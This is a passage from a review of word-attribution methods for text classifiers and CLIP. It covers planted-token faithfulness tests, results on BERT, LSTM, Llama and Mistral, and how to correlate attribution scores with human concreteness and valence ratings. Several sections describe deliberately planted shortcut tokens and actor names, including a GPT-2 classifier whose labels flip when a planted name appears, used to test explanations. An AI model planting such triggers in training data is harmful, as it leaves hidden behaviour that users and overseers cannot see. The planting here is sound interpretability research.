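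|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| IG on the logit, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| IG on the logit, mask baseline (BERT) or unknown-word baseline (LSTM) | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 |
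| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

On BERT, the gradient norm found the planted tokens almost every time. Its only result below 0.96 was 0.87, for a token in context on the long IMDB reviews. On the LSTM, it typically found one of the two tokens and missed the other. Gradient times input did badly on BERT but was perfect on the LSTM with a single token. However, its LSTM score on IMDB fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the rule needed a second token for context, so success with the simplest rule did not guarantee success with other rules, even on the same kind of network.

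### Why BERT's results look like this

Bastings and colleagues suggest that residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, may make BERT's gradients less noisy. Layer normalisation probably explains why the mean of BERT's gradient fails as a word score, although the norm of the same gradient works very well. BERT's first layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each token's summed vector, so adding the same amount to every entry of an embedding changes nothing later in the network. The entries of the gradient must therefore sum to zero, and ranking words by their mean ranks them by rounding error.

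The ranges for gradient times input and for integrated gradients with a zero baseline are identical because the two methods had the same precision in all nine combinations on BERT. This held whether Bastings and colleagues used logits or probabilities, and whether they took 100 steps or 1,000. It would happen if they scaled the sum of the word, position and segment vectors, since layer normalisation removes nearly all effect of that scale. The gradient would then change in length but not in direction along the path, so every step would rank the words the same way.

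With a mask baseline, integrated gradients did much better on the logit than on the probability, where its precision on BERT ranged from 0.27 to 0.80. Choosing between the logit and the probability made no difference for the gradient norm or gradient times input, because switching to the probability multiplies every token's gradient in a text by the same number, $p(1-p)$, which leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. This number varies between texts, and the resulting differences in scale would distort a pooled correlation. The planted-token test cannot detect them because it uses only the order of tokens within each text.

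For a BERT classifier, there is strong support for using the gradient norm to find which words the output is most sensitive to, regardless of direction. Of the signed gradient scores, integrated gradients on the logit with a mask baseline did best, although the deletion tests on BERTAgent favoured other baselines. LIME did better still on most combinations, but it requires running the classifier thousands of times per text.

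### Planted tokens and ordinary words

Unlike most ordinary words, a planted token has no meaning beyond the rule, predicts the label perfectly, and is the only part of the text that matters. In a real review, several words provide evidence for the label, and some matter only in combination. A method could find the planted token "#1" every time and still divide the credit badly between "wonderful" and "soup" in a review.

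The planted tokens' embeddings are also new, so they may be shorter or longer than those of ordinary words. Layer normalisation divides by the spread of a token's vector, which makes gradients larger where that spread is small. Some of the gradient norm's success on BERT could come from this effect. Scoring an invented token that has no connection to the label would show whether it does.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) came closer to ordinary language by planting the names of real actors. They trained GPT-2 on two-sentence excerpts from IMDB reviews, in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. When 0.3 per cent of the training reviews contained a planted name, the classifier correctly labelled 84.1 per cent of positive reviews with their original names, but only 54.3 per cent after the "negative" actor's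 name replaced the original. The name influenced many decisions but did not determine all of them, which is more typical of a word than the behaviour of "#1".

Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews and scored the name in each one twice, once with the planted actor and once with a random name of the same length and gender. A good method should give the planted name a clearly larger score. Integrated gradients separated the two names less well than both LIME and a new method that traces the output of a few attention heads back to the tokens. Comparing two names in the same position also rules out the explanation that names simply attract high scores. The test used absolute scores, so it does not check whether a method gets the direction right, and it did not include the gradient norm.

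One could adapt this design to check scores before comparing them with concreteness ratings, by training a copy of the classifier on data where a few concrete words and a few abstract words predict the label equally well. If the method still gave the concrete words higher scores, its scores would correlate with concreteness even for a classifier that did not distinguish between concrete and abstract words.

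### Results on current language models

The BERT and LSTM results date from 2021, and results on larger models are less clear. In Jantsch and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients scored higher than the simpler gradient methods on all three tasks, including film reviews. On questions about a supplied paragraph, integrated gradients scored 61.61, compared with 29.15 for gradient times input and −3.27 for the plain gradient. On completing factual statements, integrated gradients scored 14.57, gradient times input 8.69 and the plain gradient 10.80, while random scores got 8.56. However, average attention weights beat integrated gradients on all three tasks, and Jantsch and colleagues' own method beat both.

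Huang and Chan tested the same Llama model and Mistral-7B with their controlled measures. The table shows the results for the two sentiment datasets. Higher scores are better on both tests.

| Model and dataset | Test | Random | Gradient | Gradient times input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IMDB | Keeping top words | 0.551 | 0.568 | 0.570 | 0.585 |
| Llama, SST-2 | Keeping top words | 0.549 | 0.577 | 0.588 | 0.577 |
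| Mistral, IMDB | Keeping top words | 0.401 | 0.479 | 0.484 | 0.463 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | Keeping top words | 0.317 | 0.443 | 0.439 | 0.451 |
| Llama, IMDB | Removing top words | 0.412 | 0.399 | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| Llama, SST-2 | Removing top words | 0.312 | 0.290 | 0.303 | 0.304 |
| Mistral, IMDB | Removing top words | 0.420 | 0.489 | 0.496 | 0.442 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | Removing top words | 0.466 | 0.374 | 0.384 | 0.435 |

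Every gradient method beat random scores when the test kept the top words, but the margins were small on Llama. Random scores came first in three of the four comparisons when the test removed those words. Huang and Chan point out that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. They could not tell whether this was because the models need context to do the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

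These results may be somewhat unfair to integrated gradients, since Huang and Chan used only 16 steps to save memory, and Makino and colleagues found that some texts need hundreds of steps even on BERT. The plain gradient was about as good as integrated gradients in Huang and Chan's test, but in Jantsch and colleagues' test the plain gradient was no better than chance on reviews. Neither result refutes the other, because the tests differ and Jantsch and colleagues' uses only the ranking of the words. Neither study justifies assuming that gradient scores from a current language model are faithful on sentiment, so the scores need to be tested on the particular model and task and compared with random scores.

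### When methods agree with each other

Researchers who find a test too much work may instead compute scores with several methods and take agreement between them as reassurance. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared such agreement with the results of interventions. It scored internal features of GPT-2 instead of words. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features out of a large set.

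Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small neural classifier to predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences from 116 of these features. They then scored the features with integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values. Rank correlations between the methods' scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. To measure each feature's effect, they increased its activation inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the gap between the logits for "wonderful" and "awful". The correlation between the scores and the size of this effect was only 0.20 to 0.28. The correlation between the scores and the effect's direction was slightly negative, though not significantly different from zero.

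Part of this gap has little to do with the attribution methods. The scores explain the small classifier, but the interventions measure changes in GPT-2's output, and the two models may use different features. Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran the experiment with a linear classifier, for which all three methods give the same, exact scores, and the correlation between the scores and the size of the interventions' effect was still only 0.26.

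The result for direction is weaker evidence still. In the linear case, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the test sentences and in a background sample. Both samples come from the same dataset, so this difference should be close to zero and its sign largely due to chance. The weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect. Word scores can have the same problem if they are computed against an average baseline and the signed scores are then averaged over many texts.

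Agreement between attribution methods still doesn't show that their scores reflect the classifier. Integrated gradients and gradient times input are built from the same gradients, so they can share the same errors. On BERT with a zero baseline, they agreed almost perfectly but missed the planted token about half the time.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the changed features with an area under the curve of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the figure was about 0.52, even though GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of cases. They suggest that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect individually.

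## Choosing human ratings and designing the correlation

Suppose a sentiment classifier's attribution scores have passed the tests for faithfulness and correlate at 0.25 with concreteness ratings across the words of its reviews. This correlation supports the scores only if there is an independent reason to expect the task to depend on concreteness, and if a classifier that does not depend on concreteness shows a smaller correlation.

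Valence and sentiment meet the first condition. Pleasant words are evidence that a review is positive, so signed scores from an accurate sentiment classifier should correlate with valence, and a correlation near zero would suggest a fault in the scores. Pictures show visible things, so there is also reason to expect CLIP's scores to depend on concreteness, but there is no comparable reason for sentiment.

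Significance tests usually compare a correlation with zero, but zero is the wrong comparison if common words, long words or words in certain positions get high scores in any classifier. If a classifier trained on random labels gives a correlation of 0.24 on the same reviews, a correlation of 0.25 from the real classifier is almost no evidence about what it learnt.

### How researchers collect the ratings

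*Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2014) provides the most prominent collection of such ratings for English. Over 4,000 US residents rated lists of about 340 words online, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), or entered N for a word they did not know. The instructions said that a concrete word refers to something people can experience through their senses or actions, so it is easiest to explain by pointing to it or demonstrating it, while an abstract word is easiest to explain with other words. Nearly all words got at least 25 ratings, and the final list contains the 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions that at least 85 per cent of raters knew.

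The concreteness ratings correlate at 0.92 with an older collection across 3,935 shared words, so they are highly reproducible. But raters did not weigh all the senses equally, as the instructions asked. Ratings are higher for things people experience strongly by sight or touch, and lower for things they experience strongly by hearing. For example, "noisy" is rated 1.69 and "deafening" only 1.41. A classifier of concert reviews that relied on words for sounds would therefore seem to favour abstract words.

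*The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) provides imageability ratings for 5,553 words, with about 33 ratings per word on a 7-point scale. The same people who rated a word's imageability also rated it on eight other properties, including concreteness. Imageability and concreteness had a correlation of 0.91, so if attribution scores correlate with both, the two results are close to being the same finding.

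The largest valence collection that Scott and colleagues compare with their own covers 13,915 words, most with 18 to 30 ratings. Its raters judged how each word made them feel, from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy), and the researchers later reversed the scale, so it is worth checking which direction a copy of the data uses. The two collections agree closely on valence, with a correlation of 0.93, but less well on arousal (how exciting or calming a word is), at 0.62. Valence suits signed scores. For an unsigned score such as the gradient norm, distance from the middle of the valence scale is a better match, because "awful" and "wonderful" should both score high.

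### Words without a usable rating

Brysbaert and colleagues left names and most inflected forms out of their ratings. One can match "movies" to "movie", but actors' names drop out of the analysis, even if the classifier relies on them. It helps to report the share of the total absolute attribution score that belongs to words with ratings.

Grammatical words have odd ratings. "Himself" is rated 3.50 and "on" 3.25, while "religion" is rated 1.71. Grammatical words make up a large part of any text, so their ratings can dominate a correlation even though they mean little. Repeating the analysis with only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs shows whether this happens.

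Many words have several senses but only one rating. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, gives the example of "deed", which some raters may take as a legal document and others as an action. Scott and colleagues had some people rate 379 ambiguous words alone and others rate them with a sense specified, as in "solution (chemical)". The rating for the bare word did not always match the rating for its main sense. Montefinese, Gregori and colleagues (2023), in *CONcreTEXT norms*, avoided the problem by collecting reliable ratings of words within sentences. But such ratings do not exist for a new review, so a researcher would have to collect them.

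Ratings near the middle of the scale often hide disagreement. If half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 2, although nobody thought the word was moderately concrete. Pollock examined 14,592 nouns from Brysbaert and colleagues' collection, and only a handful of those with averages near 3 had a standard deviation even slightly below 1. *Beyond concreteness* gives "game" and "side" as typical examples.

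In *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023) trained a classifier to tell 500 mid-scale nouns from 500 very concrete or 500 very abstract ones, using features such as sensory ratings and frequency. Its accuracy was 93 per cent for mid-scale against concrete nouns, but only 75 per cent for mid-scale against abstract ones. Mid-scale nouns are therefore more like abstract nouns than concrete ones, and a rating of 3 is a poor midpoint between 1 and 5.

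Pollock advises using words whose ratings have low standard deviations, and Knupleš and colleagues suggest filtering out mid-scale words or treating them in finer detail. Keeping only the two ends of a scale usually makes a correlation larger, so a result from filtered words should be reported alongside the unfiltered result.

### Ratings predicted by models

Models can now supply ratings for words that people have not rated. Kewenig, Skipper and Vigliocco (2025), in *A multimodal transformer-based tool for automatic generation of concreteness ratings across languages*, trained a network on the concreteness ratings by Brysbaert and colleagues, using CLIP's representations of the words. Its predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.93 for single words and 0.85 for longer expressions. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated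 Estimates*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate German words. Correlations with human ratings were above 0.82 for concreteness and above 0.75 for valence, but lower for arousal.

Results are worse across a wider range of properties. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open language models rate over 100,000 words on 14 properties. Each model's average correlation with human ratings was between 0.48 and 0.67. On average, 16.9 per cent of the variance in ratings came from idiosyncrasies in how individual models rated particular words. The share was 4.8 per cent for valence and 34 per cent for gender association, so the choice of model matters much more for some properties than for others.

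Predicted ratings can also make a test circular. Comparing CLIP's attribution scores with the ratings by Kewenig and colleagues would partly compare CLIP with itself. A language model's training data may have included the published ratings, which would make its predictions look better on rated words than on the unrated words where people need them. Human ratings are safer for the main analysis, and predicted ratings can then help check whether adding the words without human ratings changes the result.

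### Occurrences, words and texts

A word has one human rating but a separate attribution score each time it appears. One can therefore compute the correlation over all *occurrences*, or average each word's scores and then compute it over distinct words (*types*).

The choice can change the result considerably. Suppose a word's long-run average score has a correlation of 0.4 with its rating, but differences between words account for only 10 per cent of the variance in scores and context accounts for the rest. If each word occurs $k$ times, the correlation after averaging is

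$$r = 0.4\sqrt{\frac{0.1\,k}{1+0.1\,(k-1)}}$$

This gives a correlation of 0.13 for single occurrences and 0.33 for averages of 20 occurrences. The first measures how well concreteness predicts a word's score in one place, and the second measures how well it predicts the word's typical score. Published correlations of the two kinds are therefore not comparable.

Repeated words also make a result look more certain than it is. With 200,000 occurrences, the usual formula gives a small correlation a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.004. But if those occurrences come from 5,000 distinct words, there are only 5,000 separate ratings, which would give a margin of about ±0.03.

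Averaging avoids this false precision, but the average for a rare word is noisy. It therefore makes sense to require a minimum number of occurrences or give common words more weight. Averaging also discards context, which matters when a word has several senses.

Pooling words from several texts can produce a correlation that exists in none of them. For example, suppose two reviews have three words each. In the first, the concreteness ratings are 5, 4 and 3 and the unsigned scores are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. In the second, the ratings are 3, 2 and 1 and the scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation is −1 within each review but +0.48 across all six words, because the first review has both more concrete words and larger scores. Subtracting each review's average from its ratings and scores removes this effect, but normalising the scores alone may not remove it.

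A *mixed model* can handle repeated words and differences between texts in one analysis. Kriegmair and Wulff used one to separate the effects of words and language models on ratings, and a similar structure suits words and texts:

$$a_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the score of word $i$ in text $j$, and $x_i$ is the word's rating. The term $u_i$ captures whatever else is particular to the word, $v_j$ captures what is particular to the text, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the remainder. The slope $\beta_1$ is the quantity of interest. Including $u_i$ keeps 500 occurrences of one word from counting as 500 independent pieces of evidence. Replacing $x_i$ with its difference from the text's average rating gives an estimate of the slope within texts.

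Conde and colleagues prefer Spearman's correlation to Pearson's because outliers affect it less. This reason also applies to attribution scores, since a few words in a text often have scores far larger than the rest. But if most scores are close to zero, their order is mostly noise, and Spearman's correlation gives it as much weight as the order of the few large scores. When the two coefficients differ widely, a plot of the scores against the ratings will usually show why.

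### Correcting for noise

Random errors in the ratings or the scores make a correlation smaller. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variance that is not random error. To estimate it for ratings, one can split the raters into two groups and correlate the groups' averages, with an adjustment because each group is only half the size. For a word's average attribution score, one can split the texts in the same way. The standard correction is

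$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of ratings} \times \text{reliability of scores}}}$$

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.9 and the attribution scores have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect underlying relationship would give an observed correlation of only about 0.67, the square root of 0.9 × 0.5. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.25 for this unreliability gives 0.25/0.67, or 0.37. The scores are usually less reliable than the ratings, so collecting more texts will often help more than finding better ratings.

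The correction does not make the evidence stronger, because it enlarges the margin of error by the same factor. It also corrects only for random error. If an attribution method gives high scores to the first word of every text, this bias will appear in both halves of the texts and count as reliability. Splitting the texts also misses differences between training runs. Including these requires retraining the classifier with a different *random seed*, the number that sets its random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

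### Other properties that could explain the result

Word frequency is the confounder people usually suspect, because a classifier sees common words more often in training and their average scores are less noisy. However, among 5,448 fairly common nouns, Knupleš and colleagues found no correlation between concreteness and frequency (−0.00) and only a weak one between concreteness and the number of senses (−0.11). Frequency is therefore unlikely to explain a correlation among such nouns, but it could still explain one in an analysis of all words, where the most common ones are grammatical.

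Emotion is a more serious confound for a sentiment classifier. In the same nouns, concreteness had a correlation of −0.28 with arousal and −0.32 with dominance (how much control a word suggests). A classifier that relied on emotional words and ignored concreteness could therefore give abstract words higher unsigned scores. The age at which people learn a word also matters, as Scott and colleagues found that it had a correlation of −0.38 with concreteness.

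Part of speech can have a similar effect. If a review's adjectives carry most of the sentiment and its nouns are more concrete, concreteness will correlate negatively with unsigned scores even if the two are unrelated within each part of speech. Brysbaert and colleagues showed raters words without context, so they had to choose whether to rate a word like "stop" as a noun or a verb. Word length matters because long words tend to have more tokens, which raises their scores under some ways of combining token scores.

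Word position can also create a correlation between attributions and human ratings. Reviewers may describe the plot first and give their verdict last. If they do, an attribution method that gives higher scores to words near the end of a text will also give higher scores to words that express a verdict.

### Scores from classifiers with nothing to learn

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested whether attribution methods favour certain tokens or positions when no token or position predicts the label. They generated randomly labelled sequences of 20 tokens. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and a third contained different punctuation marks in random order, each used once. Each dataset had 8,000 sequences for training and 1,000 for testing.

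Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, with ten random seeds each. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers applied six attribution methods and recorded which token had the highest score in each test sequence. Without bias, the top token would fall equally often on each position and each kind of token. They measured how far the results departed from this even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for no difference to 1 for the maximum. The table shows the results for the dataset with "table", "the" and full stops, combined across the ten seeds.

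| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

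The plain gradient had the strongest position bias on BERT in all three datasets, reaching 0.53 on full stops and commas. On ModernBERT, its position bias reached 0.66 on full stops and commas, with a strong bias toward the first token, but only 0.05 on the varied punctuation. Overall, BERT was more prone to position bias and ModernBERT to token bias. The biases also differed between training seeds by more than chance would produce.

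Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not detect any of this. Kamp and colleagues computed them on the varied punctuation, where all values were between −0.07 and 0.01 and the plain gradient looked no worse than the other methods. This makes sense, because removing a token can't change the output much if the classifier has learnt nothing. The tests correctly showed that the top token had little effect, but they did not show that the methods kept choosing the same kinds of token.

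Kamp and colleagues attribute the bias to the methods, but this is only partly established, because a classifier trained on random labels can still respond slightly more to some tokens or positions than to others. However, the methods gave different patterns for the same classifiers, so the classifiers can't be the only source of the bias. For a study of word ratings, the source matters less than the fact that scores can favour certain words even when the classifier has learnt no connection between those words and the label.

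Kamp and colleagues also tried a task that the classifiers could learn. Each text had three sentences, either all with a causal statement or all without one, and the sentences appeared in all six orders. Both models classified almost every text correctly. BERT's highest score still fell slightly more often in the last sentence than in the others, especially in texts without causal statements. The biases were mostly small, and on ModernBERT they were at most 0.11. The random-label results therefore probably exaggerate the problem for a well-trained classifier. They also concern only the top token in each text, whereas a correlation uses all the words.

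In the random-label experiments, the method that differed most from the others always had the largest position bias, and it had the largest token bias in four of six cases. A correlation that appears only with such a method is therefore suspect.

### Checks in a study of college essays

Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) checked word scores in two ways in *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*. Research assistants and admissions officers read 3,131 short essays about applicants' activities and noted whether each showed any of seven qualities, such as leadership or perseverance. Lira and colleagues fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa model for each quality and each group of raters, computed word scores with the transformers-interpret package, and averaged them over essays. "President", "leader" and "captain" had high scores for leadership, as one would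 expect.

They first checked whether a word's importance was correlated with its frequency, and found a correlation of −0.03. For intrinsic motivation, for example, "pleasure" had a higher score than "fun" but was less common. The near-zero correlation makes it unlikely that the scores simply follow frequency, but it does not rule out a curved relationship, such as higher scores for words of middling frequency. The check also did not cover word length, part of speech or position.

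The second check compared models trained on research assistants' and admissions officers' judgements of the same essays. The correlation between the models' word scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.98, depending on the quality being judged. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.57 to 0.83 among the research assistants but from 0.15 to 0.60 among the admissions officers, so noisy labels may explain some of the low correlations.

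The high correlations are harder to interpret because both models started from the same RoBERTa and used the same essays, so their word scores might have agreed somewhat even if the labels had been random. Training a third model on shuffled labels would have made it possible to measure this agreement. If the third model's word scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the others, a correlation of 0.39 would be weak evidence that the labels had shaped the scores, but 0.98 would still be strong evidence.

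A classifier can make serious errors even when its word scores make sense. Lira and colleagues report that the sentence "I donated heroin to the children's shelter" got an extremely high score for prosocial purpose.

### Controls to run

The easiest control to run is the model before fine-tuning. BERT has no trained output layer then, so the researcher attaches one with random weights, computes the word scores, and repeats this with several random layers. Signed scores will change direction from one random layer to the next, but unsigned scores may correlate with concreteness every time. If they do, that part of the fine-tuned model's correlation comes from pretraining or the attribution method rather than from training on the task.

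A model trained on shuffled labels is a closer comparison. It is trained in the same way as the real classifier and on the same texts, so word frequencies and positions match, but its labels are unrelated to the texts. It may memorise its training examples, so the word scores should come from texts it has not seen. If the real classifier gives a correlation of 0.30 and the shuffled one 0.22, the relevant result is the difference, 0.08. To estimate the margin of error of this difference, one can draw many random samples of distinct words and recompute both correlations on each sample.

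Another control keeps the classifier but uses a rating that should not matter for the task. The Lancaster norms, which *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) uses to compare language models with people, include ratings of how strongly people experience a concept through each of several senses. For film reviews, taste is a good choice because its correlation with concreteness was only 0.01 in the nouns that Knupleš and colleagues examined. Smell is a worse choice because its correlation was 0.29. Taste would not work as a control for restaurant reviews, where it would be relevant.

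Each of these comparisons needs several random seeds, for the real classifier as well as the controls. Kamp and colleagues used ten seeds. Reporting the correlation for every seed shows whether the result depends on a lucky run. Averaging the scores over seeds would hide this.

Partial correlations then remove the influence of properties that one can measure, such as frequency, length and emotional strength. For a single such property $z$, the correlation between scores $a$ and ratings $x$ becomes

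$$r_{ax\cdot z} = \frac{r_{ax}-r_{az}\,r_{xz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{az}^2)(1-r_{xz}^2)}}$$

Suppose unsigned scores have a correlation of −0.20 with concreteness and 0.50 with emotional strength, and concreteness and emotional strength have a correlation of −0.30. The partial correlation between scores and concreteness, controlling for emotional strength, is −0.06, so emotional strength explains most of the apparent tendency for abstract words to score higher. A mixed model can control for several properties at once, including the position of each occurrence. Adding imageability as a control would be a mistake, because it overlaps so much with concreteness that little of the concreteness effect would remain to test.

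A partial correlation removes a property's influence only to the extent that the ratings measure that property accurately. The large valence collection also includes arousal ratings, with a reliability of about 0.69. If the measure of emotional strength in the example were that noisy, its two correlations would shrink to 0.42 and −0.25, and the partial correlation would be −0.11 instead of −0.06. Nearly half of that apparent preference for abstract words would come from measurement error in the control variable.

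## What studies of concreteness and related properties have found

No published study appears to have correlated gradient scores from an ordinary text classifier with concreteness ratings. The closest tests use CLIP, which scores a text paired with an image rather than a text alone, so the scores of a sentence and its words change with the image.

### Image descriptions and captions

In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, Zur, Kreiss and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to score image descriptions above captions. A description replaces an image for someone who cannot see it, while a caption adds information for someone who can. For a photograph of Jimi Hendrix, the description mentions that the picture is black and white and that he is playing an electric guitar, and the caption gives his name, the venue and the date. The original CLIP scored the description higher for 49.4 per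 cent of images, which is no better than chance. Fine-tuning on Concadia, a collection of 96,918 images with both kinds of text, raised this to about 90 per cent.

People who rely on a description have to picture the scene, so a good description should contain concrete words that are easy to visualise. To test whether such words get higher integrated-gradients scores, Zur and colleagues sampled 100 descriptions and 100 captions, each with at least one word rated for both concreteness and imageability. These texts contained 420 distinct tokens.

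In the original CLIP, the scores had a correlation of 0.20 with concreteness and 0.16 with imageability. After ordinary fine-tuning, which rewards CLIP for scoring the description higher, the correlations averaged 0.26 ± 0.08 for concreteness and 0.31 ± 0.08 for imageability over five training runs.

These correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4 per cent of the variance, and with 420 independent words its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.29. The imageability collection covers only some 5,500 words, so the imageability correlation was probably calculated from fewer than 420 words and is less certain.

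Zur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened both correlations, but the evidence is clearer for imageability than for concreteness. After fine-tuning, the interval for imageability was 0.23 to 0.39, which is above the original correlation of 0.16. The interval for concreteness was 0.18 to 0.34, which includes the original 0.20. However, the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.88, so it would be odd if fine-tuning had strengthened only one of the relationships.

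The intervals also reflect only differences between training runs. A margin of 0.08 from five runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.06 to 0.09, so a single run could easily have given a correlation of 0.18 or 0.34. The margin doesn't show how much the result would change with a different 200 texts, but resampling the texts would.

Pooling descriptions with captions could have produced some of the gain. Fine-tuning raises the total scores of descriptions relative to captions, and by completeness this tends to raise the scores of the words in descriptions too. If descriptions also contain more concrete words, the pooled correlation would rise even if the correlation within each text stayed the same.

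### Gradients through one part of the network

Zur and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP to concentrate the distinction between descriptions and captions in one part of the network. They chose a space of 256 directions, half of those available, in layer 10 of 12. They ran CLIP on a caption but overwrote its activations in this space with those from a description, and trained it to give the altered run a higher score than the unaltered caption. They did the reverse for descriptions.

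One can then ask how much of a word's score depends on that part. Let $H$ be its activations. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output $f$ at an input $x$ splits into two terms:

$$\frac{df}{dx} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial H}\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}}_{\text{through } H} + \underbrace{\text{all other routes}}_{\text{around } H}$$

For example, suppose $H = 0.5x$ and $f = 3H + 2x$. Raising $x$ by 1 raises the output by 3.5, of which 1.5 comes through $H$ and 2 comes directly from $x$. Using only one of these two terms at every step of integrated gradients gives *mediated* scores. For the Hendrix photograph, his name had positive scores overall because it matches the picture, but negative scores through $H$ because names are less common in descriptions.

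The table gives the correlations between mediated scores and ratings.

| Fine-tuning | Rating | Through $H$ | Around $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Concreteness | 0.24 ± 0.08 | 0.24 ± 0.02 |
| Ordinary | Imageability | 0.24 ± 0.08 | 0.30 ± 0.03 |
| Localised | Concreteness | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| Localised | Imageability | 0.23 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.09 |

After localised fine-tuning, most of the correlation came through the chosen part. Comparing the two routes is more informative than comparing with the original CLIP, because both routes involve the same texts, ratings and model. If integrated gradients simply gave nouns high scores in any network, we would expect the correlation to be similar on both routes, as it was after ordinary fine-tuning.

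The pooling problem remains because the localised model separates descriptions from captions mainly through $H$. The difference in average score between the two kinds of text would therefore also appear mainly in the scores through $H$. Zur and colleagues caution that they studied only one model and one dataset.

### Average word importance in photo captions

*Grad-ECLIP*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, reports a much stronger relationship in CLIP without fine-tuning. Within an attention layer, their method combines each token's value vector (the content that attention averages) with the gradient of the matching score at the layer's output, and weights the result by a softened version of the attention weights. For texts, they sum the results from the last eight layers, because using eight layers worked best when they deleted and inserted words in order of importance.

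The scores in each caption were divided by the largest, so that the top word always scored 1. Each word's average importance was the mean of its scores over captions, calculated for the 1,000 most frequent words in the validation captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A regression of average importance on concreteness had an $r^2$ of 0.32, or a correlation of about 0.57.

This result doesn't conflict with the 0.20 that Zur and colleagues found. Averaging a frequent word's score over many captions removes much of the noise, whereas most words in a sample of 200 texts occur only a few times. The attribution methods and the texts also differ. Dividing by the largest score removes differences in how well whole captions match their images, so the 0.57 is based on a word's importance relative to other words in the same caption.

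Zhao and colleagues considered whether concrete words might score higher because they appeared more often in CLIP's training data. That data is not public, so the researchers counted words in OpenWebText instead and saw no obvious relationship between frequency and importance. OpenWebText is a doubtful substitute because it recreates GPT-2's training data, which is mostly web articles rather than image captions.

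*Quantifying the visual concreteness of words and topics in multimodal datasets* (2018) found that rarer words tended to be more concrete, with a rank correlation of 0.35 in COCO captions and 0.40 in Flickr captions. This makes it unlikely that concrete words score higher because they are common. Their rarity could explain only part of the result, by narrowing down which image a caption belongs to. Even if rarity had a correlation of 0.6 with importance, the partial correlation between importance and concreteness, controlling for rarity, would still be close to 0.5.

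Part of speech is a more serious alternative explanation. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* reports that nouns average 3.52, verbs 2.92 and adjectives 2.49 in the concreteness ratings by Brysbaert and colleagues. Nouns in a photo caption usually name the objects in the picture, so CLIP may favour nouns in general rather than concrete words. Repeating the regression on nouns alone would distinguish between these explanations.

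Zhao and colleagues also tested whether CLIP could find objects from their attributes in computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. They compared its heat maps with the true positions of the objects. The average similarity was 0.67 for colour words, 0.60 for shape, 0.58 for material, 0.46 for size and 0.28 for position. Changing "sphere" to "left sphere" did not change the similarity. They infer that attributes with a concrete visual appearance contribute more to CLIP's score than abstract ones. However, size and position words require comparing objects, so CLIP may be poor at making comparisons rather than at handling abstract words.

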